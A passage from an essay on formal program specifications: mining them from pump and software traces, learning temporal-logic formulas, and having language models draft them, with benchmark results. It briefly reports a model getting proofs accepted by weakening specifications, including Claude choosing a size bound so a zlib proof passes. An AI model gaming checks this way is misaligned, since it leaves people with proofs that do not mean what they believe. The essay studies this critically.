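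Suppose the pump's maker improves how the pump responds to a blockage. A blockage builds up pressure in the line, and if it clears suddenly, the patient receives an unplanned extra dose. The new version therefore runs the motor backwards for a second to relieve the pressure, then stops it. This safer behavior violates G(b → X s), because the motor is still moving in the next cycle. If a verifier checks the code after every change, it will report the conflict, and somebody will have to change the formula and repair the proof. If the formula is in a separate design document, nobody will notice the conflict, and the next engineer who relies on the formula will misunderstand how the pump works.

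Developers can reduce the risk by testing the specification against the program. For every function they copy into Lean, Andrews and Zhang's agents run the Lean version and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and compare the results before anyone tries to prove anything about the function. A second agent, which did not write the copy, must also accept it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed.

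The comparison covers only one version of CPython, 3.15.2. Lean rechecks all the proofs on every build, but this shows only that they still hold for the copy. Someone has to repeat the comparison each time Python changes to find out whether the copy still matches it. Repeating it takes little effort because a computer does the work. A mismatch takes more effort, because somebody has to find out whether the program or the specification is wrong.

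In *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made "the inevitability of change" part of their case against program verification. They also argued that a specification is valuable only if it is independent of the program, and that it loses this independence when developers keep revising both. Gavran revisits their arguments in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026). According to Aktagon's 2026 summary of the essay, published under the same title, their argument about change was weak in 1979 and is weaker now, because people decide whether to change the specification or the code when the two conflict.

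That reply is right but incomplete, because the decision may fall to a programmer with a deadline, who can often remove the conflict by weakening the formula. A safety-critical project would be wise to have someone else approve changes to the specification.

It also helps to write formulas that a redesign is unlikely to touch. Let d mean that the pump is pushing drug towards the patient. Then

G(b → X ¬d)

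where ¬ means "not", requires the pump to have stopped pushing by the cycle after it detects a blockage. Both the old pump and the improved one satisfy this formula, because a motor that runs backwards pushes nothing towards the patient. The new formula is also closer to the requirement, which was about drug going into a blocked line and never mentioned the motor. The closer a formula is to what people want, the less often a change in the design should force anyone to revise it. It can be harder to check, though, because the verifier now needs to know which way the motor is turning.

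### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's main argument in the 1979 paper was that proofs about programs could not give people confidence in software. They said that mathematicians believe a theorem after other mathematicians have read the proof, looked for holes, simplified it and used the result in their own work, not simply because a proof exists. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, and concluded that verification was "bound to fail".

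According to Aktagon's summary, Gavran accepts the description of mathematics but does not see it as a reason to give up on verification. The summary also says that language models are helping to bring fully automatic verification closer, though it looked out of reach in 1979. Two of the old points hold up better. Engineers still cannot prove that a formal specification correctly translates informal wishes, although some newer tools let them explore how it behaves in unusual cases. Reliable engineering also depends on peer review, proven designs and several layers of defence, and a proof does not replace any of these.

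DeMillo and Lipton renewed their criticism in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a response to the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with machine-checked proofs. They ask who checks the definitions. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the total is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside it. Euler had assumed that solids have no holes, and mathematicians argued for about a century before they arrived at a definition that excluded the exceptions.

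DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the proof checker. In the summer of 2026, AI tools found faults in Lean. Its kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accepted invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. At least one independently written checker also missed the errors.

Their paper is dated 18 November 2026. Two days later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that within a day people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers and several independently written checkers had accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one. Lean's developers and the maintainers of its mathematical library had also certified it by then, although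 nobody had read the argument from beginning to end.

This largely answers the question about the checker and shows that people can have good reason to trust a proof no human has read. DeMillo and Lipton also object that an unreadable proof teaches nobody anything. That is a real loss in mathematics, but it matters little to a patient who needs the pump not to give an overdose.

The question about definitions is harder to dismiss, and Fukui agrees that it matters. Fukui says that scrutiny has moved from the proof to the formal statement, and that choosing the statement is now "the real review". For the Riemann hypothesis, that review had already gone well by the time the proof arrived. Other people had added the statement to Lean's public library years earlier, and mathematicians had studied the question since 1859.

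A pump's specification has none of these advantages. It is new and specific to one product, may well be confidential, and might have a few dozen readers in its lifetime. An overdose that the open PCA pump's designers did not foresee would be a counterexample to its specification, as the hollow cube was to Euler's formula for polyhedra.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries that even this much scrutiny is becoming rarer. People trusted seL4 and the CompCert compiler partly because reviewers had examined what the proofs covered and other researchers had built on the results, and both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by about a thousand, while the number of people who can judge the definitions has not kept up. He wants developers to say which properties they have proved and what they assumed, instead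 of calling software verified. An assessor who reads such a list for a pump can at least see that a limit on basal flow is missing.

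## The case for inferring specifications from program behaviour

A company that makes infusion pumps may have no formal specification, but it probably has older pumps that work, and it can mine a specification from recordings of what they do. *Mining Precise Specifications* (Zeller, 2012) proposes this as a way to ease a possible "specification crisis", because miners can reuse what programmers have put into working software over 60 years.

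Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, stated the premise behind much of this work, that "common behavior is often correct behavior". A program that has passed its tests presumably does most things right. Bugs that survive testing usually occur in few runs, so most recorded runs contain no error. An algorithm that keeps frequent behaviour and discards rare behaviour might therefore extract a correct rule from a faulty program, and a verifier could then use the rule to find the fault. The premise doesn't cover a mistake that every run repeats, such as a pump threshold of 100 psi instead of 10.

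### Keeping the invariants that survive

Daikon is a tool that starts from a fixed list of possible invariants and discards those that the program's runs contradict. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describe how it works:

1. Daikon adds code to the program that records the values of the variables whenever execution enters or leaves a procedure or reaches the start of a loop.
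2. It computes further quantities from the recorded values, such as the length and the sum of a list.
3. At each of these points in the program, it tests every candidate on its list. A candidate might be that a variable is constant, that x < y, that x = ay + bz + c for some constants, or that a list is in order. Daikon drops a candidate as soon as one recorded value contradicts it.
4. It reports some of the survivors only if they are unlikely to have held by chance.

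Suppose that a variable x took values in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but was never 0 itself. If all the values in the range were equally likely, the probability that v recorded values all missed 0 would be

(1 − 1/r)^v

For r = 100 and v = 200, this is about 13%, so 0 could easily be missing by chance. For v = 1,000, it is about 0.004%. Daikon reports x ≠ 0 only if the probability is below a limit the user sets.

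Ernst and colleagues tried Daikon on programs from a textbook, *The Science of Programming*, which gives formal preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants for each. They ran one program, which adds up a list of N numbers, on 100 random lists. Daikon found the textbook's postcondition, that the result equals the sum of the list. It also found that N equals the length of the list, which the program needs to work but the book's formal conditions omit. In the two chapters they tested, Daikon recovered every condition the book states formally.

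Daikon also reported that N is between 7 and 13, which was true only because the test lists had those lengths. With a more varied set of lists, its output matched the book almost exactly. A pump maker would have the same problem if every recorded pump ran at 20 ml per hour or less. Daikon might report that limit as an invariant, and an engineer would have to decide whether it is a rule or just how one ward used its pumps.

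### Mining the order of calls

Ammons and colleagues' miner learns the order in which a program may call a library's procedures. Their example is a server that communicates through network sockets. It should create a socket, prepare it with "bind" and "listen", accept connections, read from and write to each one, close each one, and finally close the socket. The example program has a bug that makes it return early under a rare condition, without ever closing the socket.

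The miner first records every call with its arguments and result. In the recorded run, creating the socket returns 7, and the calls to "bind", "listen" and "accept" then refer to 7. Accepting the first client returns 8, which the program reads from, writes to and closes. Accepting the second client returns 10.

Next, the miner links each call that uses a value to the call that produced it. An expert first has to specify, once for each library, which arguments change an object's state and which only use the object. The miner then cuts the trace into short scenarios. The user picks a type of call to start from, here "accept", and the miner collects a limited number of linked calls before and after each accept call. It replaces the numbers with names, so 7 becomes x and 8 becomes y. In the second client's scenario, 7 and 10 also become x and y, which makes the two scenarios easy to compare.

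An off-the-shelf learner uses these scenarios to build a probabilistic automaton, a state machine that records how often runs take each transition. The learner starts with a tree of all the scenarios and merges states that lead to the same next few calls with similar probability. Merging creates loops, so the automaton also accepts sequences that no run contained, such as a connection with twice as many reads and writes as any recorded one.

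Finally, the miner calculates how likely a run is to use each transition at all and deletes those below a cutoff. It can't use raw counts for this, because a run takes the first transition only once but may go round a loop thousands of times. For the server, this leaves the correct order of calls, including the final close. A verifier that examines every path through the program could then find the one that skips the close.

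Ammons and colleagues tested whether the method could find a rule about cutting and pasting in programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix. When a program claims ownership of the user's current selection, it must pass along the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that led to the claim. The miner failed to find the rule when it learned from all the programs' traces together, because there were few traces and several broke the rule.

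They therefore added one program at a time. An expert approved a specification mined from the first program, and a tool checked the next program's trace against it. If the check failed, the expert either added the trace to the training set, which produced a more general specification, or rejected it as a violation. After the first program, the other 15 gave these results:

| Result of the check | Programs |
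|---|---|
| Passed without inspection | 4 |
| Failed because the specification was still too strong | 6 |
| Broke the rule because of a bug | 2 |
| Broke the rule harmlessly | 3 |

The three harmless violations came from programs that used the selection to communicate in their own way. Ammons and colleagues concluded that the manual should have made clear that the rule doesn't always apply. The final automaton had six states and closely matched the manual's rule.

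The result is good evidence that a miner can help an expert find bugs, but weaker evidence for the premise. Almost a third of the programs broke the rule, and the expert had to keep their traces out of the training set. The expert also removed the rare states by hand, because there was too little data for the automatic method. Ammons and colleagues later compared the expert's choices with the automatic method's and found that they differed on 5 of 27 states.

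### The smallest formula that fits

A rule that links one cycle of the pump to a later one needs a temporal logic such as LTL. An LTL learner usually starts from traces that somebody has labelled good or bad, and searches for the smallest formula that accepts all the good ones and rejects all the bad ones. According to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), the 2015 tool Texada was the first to support every LTL formula on finite traces. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), Neider and Gavran note that earlier miners relied on templates or allowed only a few shapes of formula. They believed their learner was the first to learn LTL formulas of any shape without a template.

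Their method turns the question "does a formula of size n fit these traces?" into a puzzle for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The size of a formula is the number of its parts, where each event, arrow and temporal operator counts as one. G(b → X s) has size five:

1. b
2. s
3. X, applied to part 2
4. →, from part 1 to part 3
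5. G, applied to part 4

The solver has to choose a symbol for each part and decide which earlier parts it applies to. For every trace, it also has to choose a value y(i, t), which says whether part i is true in cycle t. The constraints make these choices consistent with the meaning of LTL. For example, if part 3 is X applied to part 2, then

y(3, t) = y(2, t + 1)

for every cycle t that has a next cycle. The last part is the whole formula, so it must be true in cycle 0 of every good trace and false in cycle 0 of every bad one. The algorithm tries n = 1, then n = 2, and so on until the solver finds a solution, which guarantees that no smaller formula fits.

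Suppose an engineer records a good trace of the pump in which nothing happens in cycle 0, the line is blocked in cycle 1, and the pump stops in cycle 2. In a bad trace, the line is also blocked in cycle 1, but nothing happens in cycle 2. The smallest formula that separates the two is F s, "the pump stops at some point", which omits the blockage.

The engineer then adds a good trace in which nothing happens at all. F s rejects this trace, and now no formula with fewer than five parts fits. Several formulas with five parts do, as the first three columns of this table show. (When a trace ends, X counts as false in its last cycle.)

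| Formula | Good: nothing; blocked; stopped | Bad: nothing; blocked; nothing | Good: nothing; nothing; nothing | Bad: blocked; nothing; stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F s | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| G(b → X s) | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| G(b → F s) | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| F b → F s | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| X b → F s | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |

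The last formula requires the pump to stop at some point if the line is blocked in cycle 1, and it fits only because both blockages so far happened in that cycle. Neider and Gavran's method does not rank formulas of the same size, so the solver could return any of these. The solver can produce more solutions, but somebody then has to choose between them.

The bad trace in the last column, where the pump stops one cycle too late, rules out every formula on this list except G(b → X s). More recordings of correct pumps would not have helped, because every trace that satisfies G(b → X s) also satisfies G(b → F s). But Neider and Roy point out that obtaining bad traces for medical devices may be infeasible or even dangerous. A maker could produce a late stop in a simulator or on a test bench, but only if somebody thought of that failure.

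The search also gets slow as the number of traces grows. Neider and Gavran generated 192 sets of 50 to 5,000 traces from common LTL patterns, and the solver often ran out of time on sets of more than about 2,000. In their faster method, the solver learns formulas for small groups of traces, and a decision tree combines them. With the best settings, this method finished all 192 sets, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as long.

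### Letting the learner ask

A learner can construct a trace that one formula accepts and another rejects, then ask a person to label it, instead of waiting for the right bad trace to turn up. Roy and Huang (2026) built such a learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. It lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far, picks two that differ, and asks for a label on a trace that distinguishes them. Either label eliminates at least one of the two. The learner stops when it can no longer distinguish the remaining formulas.

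The learner was tested on 36 formulas. For 20 of these, it could request a label for any sequence of events, and it found the right formula in all 100 runs. It used about 16 labels on average, ten of them for random traces at the start. Testing a finished formula on random traces worked much less well. A version of the learner that compared fewer formulas, and so needed fewer labels, gave 135 wrong answers in simulated tasks such as driving a taxi, and 60 random tests per formula exposed only three of them.

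But the "person" in these experiments was a program that had the right formula and never made a mistake. The learner was also given the size of the right formula to within one part. In one run that allowed formulas of up to nine parts, it had to generate 31 million of them, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory.

Some questions would also be awkward for a real engineer. The learner looks for the shortest trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. For G(b → X s) and G(b → F s), that trace is a single cycle in which the line is blocked and the pump is already stopped. It satisfies G(b → F s) because F includes the present cycle, but violates G(b → X s) because there is no next cycle in which the pump could be stopped. Most engineers would probably call the trace fine, and the learner would then discard G(b → X s), the formula they wanted.

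In this case the damage is small. If the engineer later rejects the late stop, the learner discards G(b → F s) too, and another formula of the same size fits all the answers:

G(X ¬s → ¬b)

It says that if the pump is running in the next cycle, the line is not blocked in this one. Only a recording that ends during a blockage would show the difference from the original rule. (Roy and Huang count ¬s and ¬b as one part each.)

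### Physical systems and faulty recordings

Pumps and engines produce continuous measurements, and the right thresholds and deadlines are often part of what engineers want to learn. Signal temporal logic (STL) therefore replaces events such as b with comparisons between numbers, and gives its operators time limits. If p is the pressure in psi, the formula

G[0, 60] (p ≤ 10)

means that the pressure stays at or below 10 psi for the first 60 seconds.

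STL also gives each trace a robustness score, which measures the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates a formula. The score for p ≤ 10 is 10 − p. For G, the score is the lowest in the time window, and for F it is the highest. Under G(p ≤ 10), pressures of 4, 7 and 9 psi score 1, while 4, 7 and 12 psi score −2. A learner can use these scores to adjust a threshold or time limit in small steps, much as engineers train a neural network, until good traces score above zero and bad ones score below.

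A formula learned in this way may become unreliable when conditions change. For example, a pump maker might learn a formula from recordings of adults and then use it on a children's ward, where flow rates are lower. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with a small sample of traces from the new conditions. Their method gives more weight to training traces that resemble the new ones, adjusts the formula, and sets the threshold for its verdicts so that they should be right at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The method assumes that the same trace should get the same label in both settings. That may be false on a children's ward, since a dose safe for an adult can be dangerous for a child.

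In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues, one of whom worked at Toyota, describe a method for industrial control systems, whose requirements they call "imprecise, non-modular, evolving, or even simply unknown". The engineer supplies a template with gaps, which for the pump could be

G(p > 10 → F[0, τ] s)

with an unknown deadline τ. The algorithm simulates the system and finds the tightest value of τ that fits all the runs so far. It then searches the model for a run that violates the resulting formula. If it finds one, it adds that run to the traces and tries again, and otherwise it reports the formula. If the result is that the pump always stops within 40 seconds, an engineer will see at once that something is wrong. Jin and colleagues found a bug in this way in a prototype controller for a diesel engine.

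Recordings can also contain errors. If some traces are mislabelled, a learner can look for a formula that fits as many traces as possible instead of all of them. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals instead with traces that have the right label but were corrupted by a faulty sensor. Its learner considers every trace that differs from the recording in at most k places. A three-cycle pump trace with the two events b and s has six entries, so k = 1 gives seven possible traces, including the original. A formula fits a good recording if it accepts at least one of these possible traces.

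Their main example is an air conditioner that must come on in the cycle after a room is both hot and occupied:

G((hot ∧ occupied) → X on)

From corrupted traces, the method learned G(on → occupied) in three of four trials. Fahim and colleagues regard this as closer to the truth than what an earlier learner found, and it does relate the right two conditions, but it reverses the rule. An air conditioner that never comes on would satisfy it, just as a pump that never stops would satisfy G(s → b), so a safety engineer could not use it to check that the air conditioner comes on when it must. Their results on other formulas were better.

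### Cost, upkeep and discovery

The most practical argument for mining is that it needs little of the work that developers avoid. For *Mining Specifications*, one author ran each X11 program for only a few minutes, mostly cutting and pasting, to produce its trace. Ernst and colleagues used existing test suites, though some programs ran more than ten times slower while Daikon recorded their variables. But somebody has to prepare the recording and judge the results. Mining therefore takes much less effort than writing a full specification, but probably not much less than writing the ten or twenty short formulas that matter most for a pump.

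Mining also helps keep specifications up to date with the code, because developers can run the miner again after each change. The improved pump's motor runs backwards for a second after a blockage, so the miner would replace the old rule with one that allows a longer delay, and nobody would have to revise a formula. The miner would do the same if the delay were a mistake, so a maker who accepts the new results without checking them has no protection against new bugs.

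It would be more useful to compare the old results with the new ones and ask an engineer to explain every difference. Ernst and colleagues similarly wanted to use invariants to warn programmers who were about to break an unwritten assumption.

The best-supported claim is that miners discover rules nobody wrote down. In the X11 experiment, the automaton showed a common pattern in which programs claim the selection repeatedly until a second call confirms that they own it. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) similarly claims that STL learning can identify behaviour in patients' records that is not obvious to the eye.

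Neider and Gavran give a more detailed example. ZooKeeper is a program that coordinates groups of servers, which have to agree on a leader. A testing tool had found a sequence of messages after which the servers chose different leaders. They generated 20 traces from that sequence and 20 from one that ended in agreement, and asked their learner for the smallest formula that separated them. The answer was

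¬received(2, 1) U committed(1)

where U means "until". In words, server 1 had received no message from server 2 before it committed to a leader. This wasn't a bug, because a leader without a majority can do nothing in the next phase. But 40 traces full of messages had come down to one line that an engineer could understand, although preparing them still took a lot of manual work.

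## The case for specifications drafted by language models

Unlike a specification miner, a language model can read the requirements as well as the code. Supporters think a learned specification therefore no longer has to repeat what the program does. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that Daikon and similar tools cannot capture what users want beyond the program behaviour the tools observe, whereas a language model can start from the intended meaning. Some evidence comes from Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. Postconditions that models drafted from ordinary-language descriptions caught one bug in eight, including some that Daikon had missed.

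The model may still copy a mistake from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this danger using programs that may or may not be correct. The model may also reproduce an omission in the requirements. The open PCA pump's requirements set no limit on basal flow, so a faithful translation would not set one either.

### From a requirement to a draft

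Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning*, outline how drafting could work. Their plan is a blueprint rather than a finished tool, but it contains the usual steps:

1. An engineer gives the model the requirement in a structured prompt.
2. The model proposes a candidate precondition and postcondition.
3. A verifier checks the candidate and returns any counterexamples and failed proofs.
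4. The model repairs the candidate and sends it back to the verifier, as often as necessary.
5. An expert reviews the result, with the help of a record that links each clause to the requirement behind it.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) turns the first four steps into a test for language models. An AI agent gets a programming problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It can try its draft on three sample cases, read the error messages and revise, within 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50. Hidden tests then check the result in place of the expert.

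One of their examples asks for the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list a of n numbers, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list. If r is the program's answer, a good draft would be

precondition: a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever 0 ≤ i < j < n

postcondition: either r = −1 and no a[i] equals k, or 0 ≤ r < n, a[r] = k and a[i] ≠ k for every i < r

The table shows four faulty drafts from the same example, each with a test that exposes it. The last column assumes the code is a correct binary search, which finds k by repeatedly halving the sorted list.

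| Fault in the draft | Test that exposes it | Verifier's verdict on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the one before | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid list | Accepts |
| Does not require the list to be in order | 3, 2, 3 is not a valid list | Rejects |
| Does not allow −1 | For k = 24, the right answer is −1 | Rejects |
| Allows any position that holds k | For k = 20, position 3 is a wrong answer | Accepts |

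The verifier accepts the first draft because code that works for every sorted list also works for sorted lists without repeats. It accepts the last because the leftmost position of k is a position that holds k. Feedback from the verifier therefore steers a model away from drafts that require too much of the code, but not from those that require too little.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered good draft specifications. Verus rejected 1,420 of the 1,793 versions in which they had loosened the precondition or tightened the postcondition. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores drafts for Java programs separately for each kind of fault, so the scores show which repair is needed.

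### The intent-formalization programme

In March 2026, Lahiri proposed a research programme on "intent formalization", the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri's premise is that many people now accept AI-written code without reading it, so a specification may be the only remaining link between the code and what they want.

The programme covers four levels of specification. The lightest are tests, meaning example inputs with the expected outputs. The second level is conditions that the computer checks while the program runs, and the third is logical conditions that need a verifier. The most complete specifications are written in special-purpose languages from which a tool generates correct code. A system called 3DGen translated the prose standards for 20 network data formats into such a language and produced verified programs that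 read data in those formats. Lahiri does not think every project needs a specification this complete. A few tests may be enough if they cover the points where a request is most likely to be ambiguous.

"Remove duplicates" is one such request. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every repeated number and return [1, 3, 4]. For a user who wants the second result, Lahiri offers a postcondition that amounts to

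x is in the result exactly when x appears once in the input

No tool can determine from the code which version the user meant. Lahiri admits that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user" and calls validation the central bottleneck. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by the creator of Lean, adds that a medical device's specification also expresses values, so somebody has to decide what "correct" means.

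Since users have limited patience, Lahiri wants automatic scores that stand in for some of their judgement. One method needs only examples, each with an input i and a correct output o. A draft S is sound on the examples if it accepts all of them:

S(i, o) is true for every example (i, o)

The method then alters the correct outputs and measures completeness as

number of altered outputs that S rejects / number of altered outputs

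These scores measure whether a draft is too strong and whether it is too weak. (Agarwal et al. and Wang et al. use "sound" and "complete" the other way round.) The scores can be computed before anyone writes the program.

The postcondition for removing duplicates accepts the correct output [1, 3, 4], so it is sound on that example. Four altered outputs give it a completeness of 50%:

| Altered output | Verdict |
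|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | rejects |
| [1, 3] | rejects |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | accepts |
| [4, 3, 1] | accepts |

The third output satisfies the postcondition even though the program has added a duplicate, so the postcondition has a gap. The fourth is wrong only if the user cares about the order, which only the user can say. The score also depends on whether the alterations resemble mistakes that people and models make.

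Such scores have revealed faults that experts overlooked. GPT-4 drafted a specification for a program that finds the numbers two lists have in common. The specification required every number in the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The repaired version requires a number to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists. Across the evaluation, the automatic scores revealed three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that contained copying errors.

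When the user does need to answer a question, the answer should settle as much as possible. TiCoder, an earlier system by Lahiri and others, has a model write several programs for the same request and looks for an input on which they disagree. For the two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. The method resembles Roy and Huang's learner, but with programs in place of formulas. In a small study, TiCoder roughly doubled how often developers judged AI-written code correctly. For large tasks, though, generating enough programs takes a lot of computation.

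Asking questions doesn't always improve the specification. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) let a model ask a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions before another step translated the clarified task into Lean. On 189 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower with questions than without them when it both asked the questions and wrote the Lean. The scores rose when Sonnet asked the questions and GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the Lean. These are point estimates, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

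### What the benchmarks measured

The easiest way to score a draft is to check whether it is well formed. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol draft specifications for 350 Lean tasks with four set-ups. Between 69% and 96% of the attempts passed Lean's type checker, depending on the set-up and the set of tasks. A specification that passes is well formed, but it can still be about the wrong thing.

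Verifier acceptance is a stricter score but still a poor one, for the reasons in the table of faulty drafts. Beg and colleagues report that 83–95% of verification attempts succeeded when three models wrote conditions for C programs in a single try. These successes show that the code met the conditions, but not whether the conditions were what anyone wanted. To measure how much acceptance overstates quality, Wang and colleagues checked 7,081 accepted drafts by older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4. They looked for empty specifications, ran concrete tests and compared each draft logically with a reference specification. Almost a quarter of the drafts failed at least one test, and only 42% passed all the checks.

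A higher acceptance rate did not reliably mean that a model's drafts matched the reference more often. Verus accepted drafts from DeepSeek-Reasoner on 24 percentage points more tasks than drafts from Llama 4, but the two models' match rates did not clearly differ.

Tests are better, but they also miss errors. Verus proved that 63% of the drafts that passed every available test were equivalent to the reference. The others are not all wrong, because a proof can fail even when two specifications mean the same thing. The reference can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues identified 61 suspicious references and judged 36 probably defective. In one existing task that Nair and colleagues used, the reference for a triangle's area has a misplaced condition, so it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's draft correctly requires 3.

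Tests of the output can also miss a faulty precondition. As a control, Nair and colleagues wrote a specification that scored perfectly on such tests even though its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle.

Three 2026 benchmarks ran or checked the drafts instead of relying on acceptance. Agarwal and colleagues used problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors submit inputs designed to break each other's programs. These inputs provide wrong answers from real programs. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used short Python functions and the Rocq proof assistant. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) had models write TLA+ from descriptions of systems. The table gives the share of tasks on which the draft passed.

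| Task | Best result | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 581 contest problems, in Verus | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.8% | GPT-5.3 Codex, 57.8%; Claude Opus 4.6, 51.1%; Kimi K2.6, 25.5%; DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24.3%; GLM 5.1, 21.5% |
| 164 short functions, in Rocq | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 28.0% | GPT-5, 15.2%; Claude Opus 4.5, 14.6%; GPT-4o, 4.3%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.8%; DeepSeek V3.1, 1.2% |
| System descriptions, in TLA+ | 16%, or 26% if the model also gets the interface names | Open models, at most 1% |

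The Rocq scores understate the quality of the drafts because they also depend on how well a language model can write proofs. To pass, a draft needs a machine-checked proof, written by a model, that it accepts each of the correct examples, which average about 756 per function. The best proof-writing model managed this for only 50 of the 164 functions when given specifications written by human experts, and for 46 when given Gemini's drafts. The benchmark therefore can't show whether Gemini's drafts are much worse than the experts'. Many models did have trouble with Rocq's syntax, and only 8% of DeepSeek V3.1's drafts were well formed.

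The Verus scores are more informative because the evaluator can run a draft as ordinary code when a proof fails. They also suggest that specifying a task is a different skill from programming it. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification and found that the model had solved 153 of them in Python. The model was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, approving 49 of the 191 faulty ones it was shown.

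All the leading models in the table have stronger successors, so the scores are probably out of date. The TLA+ result is still a warning for pump makers. Every model Bisharat and colleagues tested wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+. A pump controller runs for hours and responds to events in many different orders, so it is more like the systems specified in TLA+ than like a function that sorts a list.

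### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Sceptics accept that models can write proofs unsupervised, because a checker rejects the bad ones. But no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out. As proofs become easier to produce, the specification therefore becomes the bottleneck, and a model that writes both can get a proof accepted by changing the specification.

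Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of how faithfully models translate mathematics. The original statement was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. This is false, since 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. In its formal version, the model made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met, and the formal version can be proved even though the original statement is false.

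They also describe asking Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers using a published method called Raft. Claude returned more or less the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. This weakens the claim that models start from the requirement or the code, because here the draft seems to have come from memory. In that benchmark, the leading models' specifications scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

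A formal specification can be wrong even when there is a published standard to follow. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote a large collection of security software with proofs. One specification did not match the standard for FrodoKEM, an encryption method, which led to a defect in the code. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications themselves, and it leaves the final judgement to the engineer.

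Advocates mostly concede that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications, but they see this as progress. Kleppmann argues that a specification is far easier to write than a proof, and considers mistranslation from ordinary language a manageable risk. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* suggests a shortcut in which the user and the model write a slow program simple enough to be obviously correct, and the model then writes a fast one and proves that the two are equivalent.

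The same essay describes how Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(d)) = d

for all data d smaller than about a gigabyte. Almost anyone can understand this statement, which is a real advantage over thousands of lines of code. But it would also hold for a program that never made anything smaller. The size limit came from Claude, which picked a bound that allowed the proof to go through. It does little harm here, but it is a small case of what the sceptics fear.

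Advocates' best answer is to test specifications as thoroughly as programmers test code. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) did this for 52 algorithms from a standard textbook that AI agents had already implemented and specified. For each algorithm, agents wrote a tiny example and tried to prove the expected result from the specification alone. If the proof is impossible, the specification is probably too weak.

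Eight of the 52 specifications had gaps. The one for adding an entry to a hash table, which stores data in a fixed number of slots, let the program report failure every time, even when the table had room. Another was for Prim's algorithm, which connects every point in a network using the links with the lowest total weight. Its postcondition required little more than arrays of the right shape. For a triangle whose links have weights 1, 2 and 3, the agents could not prove that the program picks the links with weights 1 and 2. They could prove this after criticism from the authors and several rounds of repair.

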